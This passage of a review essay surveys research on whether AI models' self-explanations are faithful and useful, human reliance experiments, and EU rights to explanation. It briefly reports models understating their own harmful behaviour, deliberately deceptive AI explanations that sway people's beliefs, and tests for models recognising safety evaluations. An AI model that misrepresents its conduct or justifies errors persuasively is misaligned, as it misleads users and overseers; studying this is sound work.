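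A more likely cause is that models do not try to predict their own behaviour. In 30 chains of thought from a DeepSeek-R1 model, the researchers found no attempt to work out what the model itself would answer. The model reasoned as if another system, which it could not inspect, had made the prediction. Instructions to predict its own answers raised the success rate only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for knowing what it would do in a separate conversation. Mayne adds that some people find this reassuring because they would rather models did not understand themselves well.

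These failures are compatible with the gains that Mayne, Kang and colleagues found, because the two tasks require different levels of precision. A predictor can use an explanation that mentions high blood pressure to infer which way that feature pushes the answer, and this is often enough to choose between two options. But it cannot infer whether the answer changes at 110 or 125. The smallest edit that changes the answer lies right at that boundary, where a rough idea of the model's criteria is least useful. The later study also grouped most numbers into broad ranges, and its predictors were still wrong about a fifth of the time. The two studies used mostly different models, so better models may explain some of the difference in results.

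The manager could therefore learn something from the assistant's statement that a long commute affected its verdict, but should not rely on a claim that a commute of eighty minutes instead of ninety would have changed the verdict.

### The dispute over privileged access

A self-explanation might help a predictor only because it is a sensible argument for the answer. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a recently hired saleswoman would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her short time at the company, and Claude's on her low pay and junior position for her age and degree. When a second profile gave her a longer time at the company and a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five predictors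 got this right when they read the model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

Self-explanations produced higher gains than other models' explanations in all five model families, but the difference was small, ranging from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. In each family, explanations from models that had no part in the original answer provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

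The researchers attribute the difference to privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. Their comparison does not establish this, because the other models were justifying their own answers and had not studied the model whose behaviour the predictors had to guess. An observer who had seen hundreds of that model's decisions might have explained them just as well. In some trials the model also wrote its explanation before its answer, so the explanation could influence the answer without any introspection.

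A fairer test trains two models on the same data about the behaviour of one of them, then checks which predicts that behaviour better. Binder and colleagues used this test in 2024 and found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. Critics replied that a model is good at predicting any model similar to it, and that it is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that models benefit from access to their own learned concepts but that these results do not show that models examine how they process information.

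In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) extended the test to models' internals. They trained models to describe what kind of text activates a given internal feature, to predict what would happen if researchers replaced some activations, and to predict how an answer would change if a hint were missing from the prompt. On the hint task, Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour exactly in 83% of cases with training and 9% without it. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour exactly in 58% of cases.

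Similarity again explains some of the advantage. Close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features about as well as it did, while a much larger Llama model did worse. The explanations also came from specially trained copies, while the model under study stayed fixed. Asking an ordinary assistant for its reasons does not give it this ability. Li and colleagues say that when the stakes are high, such explanations always need checking against experiments on the model.

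*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no privileged access in a similar comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how a model would respond to altered prompts. Both became much better at judging new claims, but each learned to predict the other model as well as that model predicted itself. Since Li and colleagues used nearly the same pair of models, the different results probably come from the tasks or the training methods.

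Evidence for self-knowledge is weaker still when models describe themselves in general terms. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own conduct, such as whether they would give in to pressure or misuse a tool, with their behaviour in nine evaluations. The models' predictions about themselves were no more accurate than their answers to the same questions about capable AI agents in general. They also understated their own harmful behaviour relative to that of a generic agent. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models were no better at identifying their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, than at identifying that of other models.

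In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that even privileged access would not be enough for introspection. All of a model's computations use its internal states, so a correct answer that depends on those states is not necessarily a report about them. Introspection in their strong sense also requires the model to represent its own states as such, for example by representing that its answer was a guess. They accept that Binder and colleagues found privileged access but note that a model could have succeeded by simulating its own response.

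Singh and colleagues then re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well or better, so the task did not require access to the activations. When the researchers scrambled the labels to remove any link to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the most common label.

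In the other experiment, first run by Lindsey at Anthropic, researchers added a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected "thought". Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts too. They still failed to distinguish the two kinds of trial when they could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on the original Claude model. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models are incapable of it.

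Sarkar's phrase "outputs like any other" is therefore too dismissive if it means that self-explanations carry no information about the model. The evidence that this information comes from the model inspecting itself is much weaker. A manager who wants to anticipate the assistant's next verdict may not care about the source. But if another model can learn to predict the assistant equally well, the manager could also get an explanation that does not depend on the assistant's own account.

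### Training models to report what influenced them

If ordinary training does not reward self-knowledge, developers could reward it directly. Cheah and colleagues did this with questions such as why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose the model answers "to be helpful", but changes this to "to take credit" when the researchers insert the word "secretly". The explanation then earns a reward only if it mentions "secretly". This training raised the correlation between how much an inserted word influenced the answer and whether the explanation disclosed it to as much as 0.66.

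This worked better than teaching the models only to recognise an influence. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became much better at this, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to their explanations. When the researchers asked them to explain their answers, they often gave generic replies that denied any effect.

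The rewarded models also did well on question sets they had not trained on, with a correlation of up to 0.69. They wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations reduce the risk of a false disclosure but may leave out context that a reader needs. Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions changed each model's answers, but they did not update these records as the model changed. The improvement may therefore come partly from the model changing its decisions to match the old records, rather than from better reporting. The experiments covered only two models, each with 8 billion parameters.

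Standard training may also help. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested OLMo-3 after successive training stages and found that its explanations generally became more useful for predicting its behaviour during the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. The largest reasoning version reached a gain of 34%, although its training did not specifically reward faithful explanations. By contrast, *Strangers to Themselves* reports that training models on records of their own behaviour improved narrow self-predictions, but the improvement did not transfer broadly and the training also changed the behaviour being predicted.

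### Correct predictions from a false account

The main simulatability results come from questions with two possible answers and a fixed list of features. Nobody has yet settled how to apply the same score to free text, such as the manager's page of advice. The tests gave models no obvious reason to mislead. An average gain also doesn't guarantee that any particular explanation is reliable.

The predictors were models instructed to follow the stated reasoning even if they disagreed with it. A human manager may skim the explanation, misunderstand it or rely on their own opinion about why people resign instead. At least one predictor, from the Gemma 3 family, also seemed to favour explanations by related models.

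An explanation can help the manager predict the assistant's answer about the next employee, but it doesn't make the assistant's answers a sound basis for decisions, because a predictable answer may still be wrong. On the employee questions, GPT-5.2's predictions matched the dataset's record of who left in about 60% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's in only about 37%.

Successful prediction also does not prove that an explanation identifies the cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but the attribution graph showed no carrying. A reader who believed the explanation could still have predicted the model's answers to other sums. Realistic test questions can hide the same kind of error. Mayne, Kang and colleagues avoid unlikely combinations such as an executive on very low pay, but a tester would need those combinations to separate the effect of pay from that of rank.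 Suppose the assistant relies on an employee's junior position, but its explanation cites low pay. Predictions based on pay will usually be right where pay and rank nearly always rise together. But if a manager raises the employee's pay without offering a promotion, the assistant's verdict may not change.

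## Experiments on how people use explanations

In another group of experiments, researchers show people a model's answers, with or without explanations, and record which answers they accept. Participants in the simulatability experiments had to predict the model's answers, but not decide whether to accept them.

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones.

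### Higher accuracy with fewer errors caught

Suppose managers ask the chat assistant 100 yes-or-no questions about whether an employee will leave within a year, and it answers 80 of them correctly. Without explanations, the managers accept 85% of its right answers and reject 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right answers but reject only 25% of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves the right one, so the totals are:

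| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 78 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 81 |

With explanations, the managers' accuracy rises by three points, but they catch only half as many of the assistant's errors. They make eight fewer mistaken rejections and five more mistaken acceptances, so the explanations do harm overall if a mistaken acceptance is more than 1.6 times as bad as a mistaken rejection. The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the assistant is right. If it were right on only 50 questions and the managers behaved in the same way, explanations would lower their accuracy from 67.5% to 60%. Given that behavior, explanations raise accuracy only when the assistant is right more than about 71% of the time.

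*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging reliance by how each decision turns out. Suppose two loan applications are identical and an AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition, following the advice is appropriate in one case and not in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld instead call reliance appropriate when people accept advice that is more likely to be right than they are. By this standard, a manager who would get 60 of the 100 questions right alone, and who can't tell which of the assistant's answers are wrong, should accept them all and score 80. Explanations improve on that score only if they help the manager pick out answers to reject. In the worked case, they raise it only to 81.

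### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people it advised, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more often. In one study of deceptive reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI's advice and explanations, but the AI alone scored 87%.

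Bansal and colleagues looked for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions. Some participants had no help, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases, chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

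People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when LIME's highlights were added. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the confidence score on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to improve decisions when the AI was right and worsen them when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Highlights chosen by a person worked about as well as LIME's.

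Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5 points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise these mistakes without help, and may have learned from them to rely on the AI less.

### Whether the reader can check the answer

To explain the mixed results, Fok and Weld proposed that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. In their maze example, a person told only that a maze has a way out must trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. An AI that is often wrong can still be useful in this case, because its errors are easy to catch. The check can confirm that there is a way out but cannot rule one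 out, because a route that crosses a wall does not prove that no other route exists.

The same form of explanation can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. Readers can confirm Einstein's birthplace from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, but they can't tell whether a film review is positive from a highlighted sentence of praise, because the reviewer may go on to condemn the film.

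Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. In all five results where they did, on tasks such as mazes and trivia questions, people and the AI together did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no complementary performance. The remaining three did, but people performed just as well when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement.

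They also argue that an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision. Showing someone a route through a maze is useful even if the AI found its answer in some other way, while an accurate list of the model's weights may be useless to the person deciding. Faithful explanations may still help developers find faults, or help users learn over time what a model can do.

This account is discouraging for the manager, who can check the assistant's stated facts against the file but cannot verify from any explanation that the employee will leave, because that has not happened yet.

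### Explanations and sources in a chatbot's answers

Chat assistants usually give reasons for their answers, even when users do not ask for them. These reasons do not necessarily describe how the model reached the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied their effect in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants eventually agreed with it in nine of them.

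The main experiment had 308 participants, who each answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from "Theta", a fictional assistant. Theta was right on half of them, but participants weren't told this. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The researchers had prepared every answer in advance, using ChatGPT to write reasons for both the right and the wrong answer to each question.

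The table shows how often people agreed with Theta. The last two columns follow from those rates, and the final one assumes that people would behave the same way if Theta were right 80% of the time.

| Added to the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Correct decisions, Theta 50% right | Correct decisions, Theta 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
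| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

When people saw answers without any additions, they agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones. This happened because the study used questions that fewer than half of an earlier group had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more likely.

Explanations on their own raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. As in the worked case, people made more correct decisions overall but caught fewer errors. They could not tell good reasons from bad ones, rating Theta's justification 5.52 on a seven-point scale when its answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

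Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that drop, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68% to 77%. The best design therefore depends on the assistant's accuracy and on how serious a missed error would be. With an assistant that was right 80% of the time, an explanation with sources would give the highest score in the table, although people would catch more errors with sources alone. All four scores would be well below the 80% that people could get by accepting every answer.

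Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants got the question right 37% of the time if they clicked on a source, 24% if they had sources but ignored them, and just under 20% if they had none. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

Links also affected people who did not open them. Some participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers that lacked them. Rejecting answers without sources is sensible only if the sources are good. The links in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate links.

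An explanation can also expose an error by contradicting itself. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but it gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People agreed with those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The comparison covers only three questions with contradictory explanations, and the researchers did not insert the contradictions themselves. Even so, it shows how little people checked, since most still accepted an answer that simple arithmetic would have refuted.

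### Putting the evidence beside the answer

If few people follow links, a designer can put the evidence on the same page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this with 208 online participants and an AI fact-checker built on Qwen2.5-14B. Each participant saw eight claims with the AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents they could click to open. The AI was wrong on half of the claims. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

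Almost everyone looked at the evidence. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The type of explanation made no significant difference to reliance:

| Explanation | Used the verdict when right | Used the verdict when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

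Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have the evidence available. The result fits Fok and Weld's account, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment does not establish that it made the difference. The experiment was also too small to detect effects below medium size, so explanations of the verdict may have increased overreliance slightly. The rates are not comparable with those for Theta, because choosing "do more research" is easier than committing to the opposite answer.

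Explanations did reduce how much people read. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57% of those with one. Some participants used the explanation as a summary, and others checked it against the documents to find mistakes in the AI's logic. People who trusted the AI more tended to rely more on its explanations and less on the evidence.

People can also misjudge evidence when they read it themselves. The researchers withheld the sources' names to avoid bias, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. Several took statistics as a sign of quality. An explanation that cites figures could seem more credible for the same reason.

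### Highlights on a text that people can read for themselves

An explanation may not help people even when they have something to check against. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 people short passages, questions about them, and answers they believed came from an AI. Half of the answers were wrong. Depending on the group, participants saw words highlighted by Integrated Gradients or another attribution method, words highlighted by people, a written explanation from a person or from ChatGPT, a relevant extract from the passage, or no explanation. Each explanation supported the answer it came with, even if that answer was wrong.

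None of the explanations significantly improved people's judgements. In the set of answers used for highlights, participants judged 79% correctly with no explanation, 81% with Integrated Gradients and 72% with human highlights. In the set used for written explanations, they judged 72.5% correctly with no explanation, 77% with explanations by people and 67.5% with explanations by ChatGPT. Across all groups, they accepted 261 of the 544 wrong answers. Most groups had only about 15 people, so the experiment could have missed modest benefits or harms, as Pafla and colleagues acknowledge.

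The passages were only 125 to 175 words long, so participants could verify an answer quickly without help. Highlights might save more work in a long document, where they could point a reader to the right page. This suggests refining Fok and Weld's account: an explanation helps when it makes checking easier, so it helps little when checking is already easy.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. They rated highlights made by people as more helpful than those from either attribution method, but the group shown highlights from Integrated Gradients scored highest. Pafla and colleagues speculate that unhelpful highlights made this group read more carefully. They also suspect that people approve of highlights that match the words they would have chosen, which would make the ratings judgements of plausibility. Participants who trusted the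 AI more did worse, partly because half of its answers in the experiment were wrong. Practitioners' reports that a tool is useful warrant similar caution.

### Persuasive reasons for false claims

An explanation can be most harmful when readers have nothing else to judge by. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 1,192 people to rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict, with or without a reason, and could change their rating. Half of the verdicts were deliberately false. The researchers generated the reasons by prompting GPT-3, an early language model, to complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because".

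Labeling a false headline "true" without giving a reason raised belief in it by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding a supporting reason raised it by another 0.32. Labeling a true headline "false" without giving a reason lowered belief in it by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly less affected. Those who said they knew more about a topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive reason for it.

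Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison is weaker evidence that lies are more persuasive, because someone who already doubts a false headline can't lower their rating much when an honest explanation confirms the doubt. The trivia material also has a problem, as one published example treats the true statement that an aircraft's black box is bright orange as deceptive.

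Readers could still check whether the reason supported the verdict. When it did not, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower than when the deceptive reason was logical. The version published in 2025 as *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* likewise reports that people find illogical explanations less credible. Theta's contradictions had a similar effect. But this check fails against a logical argument that starts from a false or misleading premise, and a fluent model can easily write one.

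This problem can arise without a malicious designer. A chat assistant that has made a mistake will usually produce a justification for it when asked for reasons, and a manager who reads that justification is in much the same position as Danry and colleagues' participants.

### From online tasks to skilled work

All of these experiments recruited members of the public, mostly through online platforms, for sessions that typically lasted 13 to 30 minutes. Participants judged unfamiliar material for small payments, and their mistakes had no consequences for anyone else. By contrast, a manager, doctor or lawyer has relevant knowledge, may use the same assistant for months, and may be held responsible for the result.

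These differences could make explanations more useful or more dangerous. An experienced manager may see that a reason makes no sense for a particular job, much as Bansal and colleagues' participants recognised the AI's mistakes about books. But a professional who has seen an assistant give a hundred good answers in a row may stop checking, and an experiment with eight questions cannot detect that. Expertise does not guarantee a benefit either. Fok and Weld list a study of sepsis treatment decisions in which explanations did not produce complementary performance.

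Experiments with an AI that is wrong half the time produce many errors to study, but they reward suspicion more than most workplaces would. They also give people little chance to learn. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every question whether they had been right, but Kim and colleagues gave no feedback. In real work, feedback is often late or missing. The manager may wait a year to find out whether an employee leaves, and will never learn whether the prediction was right if the firm responds to it by offering a promotion.

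Participants also saw fixed explanations and could not ask the AI questions about them, which a conversational explanation system would allow. Each experiment counted right and wrong decisions about individual cases. If an explanation leads one manager to discover that the heading "Retention risk review" sways the assistant, the firm can remove the heading from every file. A score for individual decisions would not include that benefit. To measure it, researchers would have to follow an organisation long enough to see which faults its staff found, what they changed, and whether later decisions improved.

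## Surveys of practice and legal duties to explain

Moshkovitz and colleagues ran two surveys, one of research papers and one of people who had used explanation methods, to study how people choose these methods for their own projects and whether they check the results. Experiments on individual decisions do not show either of these things.

### What researchers publish

The first survey began with papers from three large machine-learning conferences whose abstracts contained words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, selected the 617 that were mainly about explainability and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. By its count, 77% of the papers presented a new method as their main contribution and 56% reported experiments on faithfulness. Only 11% contained a formal definition of explainability or interpretability, and 11% reported a study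 with human users.

These figures cover explainability research in general. Gemini classed about a quarter of the papers as mainly about post-hoc explanation and half as mainly about models designed to be interpretable. The figures are based on what papers claim, so a paper counts as having tested faithfulness even if the test was poor.

The researchers checked 25 of Gemini's answers and agreed with 22, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for rare features. If Gemini gave wrong answers at random 12% of the time, it would report formal definitions in 12% of papers even if none contained any. Both of the 11% figures could therefore be mostly errors, whereas correcting for the same rate would raise the 77% to about 86%. The pattern of many methods and few definitions is more reliable than the exact percentages.

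The choice of conferences also affects the result. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In smaller samples from a computer vision conference and a language processing conference in 2025, Gemini found user studies in just under 20% of papers. Formal definitions were even rarer there, appearing in 4% of the language papers and none of the vision papers.

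Definitions matter because many methods have settings with no agreed meaning. For example, nobody has specified what aspect of an explanation LIME's weighting of altered copies should control, so users can't tell a good setting from a bad one. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning could advance by trial and error, well before there was a theory of it, because predictive accuracy gave it a clear measure of progress, and that explainability has no such measure. This is a little too strong for language models, since simulatability gains and disclosure rates both measure something definite. But they measure different properties, and a method could improve on one while getting worse on the other.

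### What users report

In the second survey, 43 respondents described a recent project. Nine had used only inherently interpretable models, so the researchers analysed the other 34 separately. Of these 34, 24 worked in academia and six in industry. Feature attribution was the most common type of method, used by 24 people. Eight had used explanations written by language models, and four had studied models' internals.

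| Answer | People (of 34) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 | 52.9% |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 10 | 29.4% |
| Used a quantitative measure to check correctness | 12 | 35.3% |
| Did not check correctness | 8 | 23.5% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 15 | 44.1% |
| Found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users | 15 | 44.1% |
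| Found the method moderately or significantly helpful | 26 | 76.5% |

The sample of 34 people is so small that, even if it were random, the true share of users who don't know how to check an explanation could be from about 29% to 61%, and the share who find the methods helpful could be from 60% to 88%. It was not random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people with good experiences may have been more willing to take part. Srinivas (2026) writes in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a blog post about the project, that one aim was to find out whether successful applications were hidden in industry or in applied fields, but six respondents from industry are too few to answer that.

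The two groups add up to 41 in a sample of 34, so at least seven people found a method helpful without knowing how to check its explanations. Whether that is a problem depends on what they wanted from the method. Eighteen people wanted to debug or improve a model. A developer who learns from LIME that a classifier relies on the word "Posting" can look for that word in the training data, remove it and retrain the classifier. The developer then benefits even without a way to judge the explanation itself.

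Twenty respondents wanted to enhance trust. A report of success at this goal is harder to interpret, because explanations can make people more confident without helping them tell good reasons from bad, as happened with the fictional assistant Theta. Five respondents assumed without testing that their explanations were correct because they matched expectations, which is a judgement of plausibility. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which data scientists were enthusiastic about interpretability tools they misunderstood.

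The reports of benefit are good evidence that these users valued the methods, but weak evidence that the explanations were faithful or led to better decisions. Srinivas concludes that users get value from the tools in ad hoc ways, if at all, and cannot measure that value.

### The right to an explanation in European law

Only three of the 34 respondents named regulatory compliance as a goal. The law is still a useful guide to what people need explanations for, because it gives some of them a right to demand one.

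The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions, the person can usually ask for human intervention, state their point of view and contest the outcome. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which is not binding, so lawyers long disagreed about whether people had a right to one.

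The EU's Court of Justice confirmed the right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A woman had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated assessment rated her as financially unreliable, and the company that made the assessment declined to explain it, citing trade secrets among other defences. According to *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the consumer federation BEUC, the Court held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of a specific automated decision. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, in a form the person can understand and in enough detail for them to exercise their other rights, such as contesting the decision.

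The Court ruled that a company cannot comply just by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

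The Court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual. A credit agency can calculate one by changing an entry and running its model again. A firm that uses a chat assistant can do the same by altering the file, repeating each run to allow for chance. The firm should not rely on asking the assistant what would have changed the decision, since models usually answer that question badly.

The GDPR right may not help the employee in the personnel case, because the manager makes the decision and the assistant only advises. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The rule could therefore apply to the firm if a manager regularly adopts the assistant's verdict without much thought.

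The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, fills part of this gap. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the right to an explanation covers decisions that a deployer (an organisation using an AI system) makes on the basis of the system's output, even if a human takes part. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

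A firm can meet part of this duty without an explanation method. To explain the system's role, it must disclose who consulted the assistant, what they asked, and how much weight they gave the reply. The manager can answer these questions better than any tool applied to the model. A post-hoc method could help explain the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not require one. According to Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), an Austrian government guide for companies, the article also gives no detailed instructions about what an explanation must contain. A firm might copy the assistant's stated reasons, even though these can omit whatever determined the verdict.

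The right covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's third annex, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes many uses in employment, education and credit. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that for these two reasons its practical effect may be limited. The right is also difficult to apply when an ordinary chat assistant is used for decisions about staff, because a system's high-risk status depends on its intended purpose and the developer may not have intended that use.

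### When the AI Act's right applies

Amendments in 2026 made the starting date of Article 86 uncertain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set most of the requirements for them. For systems in the third annex, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the regulation did not postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without their own starting date still apply from 2 August 2026.

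As worded, Article 86 already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that determines which systems are high-risk will not apply until December 2027. The amendment does not settle whether people can use the right before then. A firm could argue that they cannot, because no system legally counts as high-risk yet. An affected person could reply that legislators who wanted to delay Article 86 would have listed it with the other postponed provisions.

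Another clause may keep older systems outside the rules for longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed sections take effect, the Act will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A credit-scoring program could stay exempt for years because its design may not change, but a chat assistant whose developer keeps replacing the underlying model would probably lose the exemption sooner.

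### Documents about a model

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports, called system cards, with new models. Both the required documentation and system cards differ from a right to an explanation in who receives the information and what it describes.

| | Who provides it | Who receives it | What it describes |
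|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR right | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | The person concerned | The logic applied in that person's case |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| AI Act, model documentation | The model's developer | Regulators and firms that build on the model | How the developer built and tested the model, and its capabilities and limits |
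| System card | The model's developer | The public | Test results, known risks and safeguards |

The required documentation includes a model's architecture, number of parameters, training process, data sources and energy use. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

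System cards began as a voluntary practice. They typically report how a model performed on tests of its abilities, how often it complied with harmful requests, and whether it showed bias or deceptive behaviour. These results can help a firm decide whether to use the model. Some of the tests use post-hoc methods, such as examining a model's activations for signs that it recognises a safety test.

Neither kind of document explains an individual output. Both are written before the manager pastes in the file, so they can't mention the heading "Retention risk review", and they describe averages. Suppose a system card reported that adding signs of age to otherwise identical files changed the assistant's verdict in four cases out of a hundred. The employee would learn that the assistant has a fault, but not whether that fault changed their own verdict. That information could still support a complaint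 about the firm's use of the assistant, and a regulator might find it more useful than an explanation of one verdict.

Documents also go out of date. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, notes that developers alter a model's parameters, safety filters and standing instructions after release. Firms that use the model also change their prompts and the documents it can search. A system that a regulator inspects one week may therefore behave differently the next. The review finds that organisations often have no record of how a given output was produced and no named person responsible for it. Investigating an individual verdict would require the exact prompt, the model version and its settings. The firm can save these at the time, but may be unable to reconstruct them a year later.

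### Explanations between opposed parties

Both European rights place the duty to explain on the organisation whose decision the person may want to challenge. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this defeats the purpose of a post-hoc explanation. They distinguish cooperative contexts, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, where the parties' interests conflict. Developers debugging their own model are in a cooperative context, while a bank that must explain a refused loan is in an adversarial one because the applicant may use the explanation to show discrimination.

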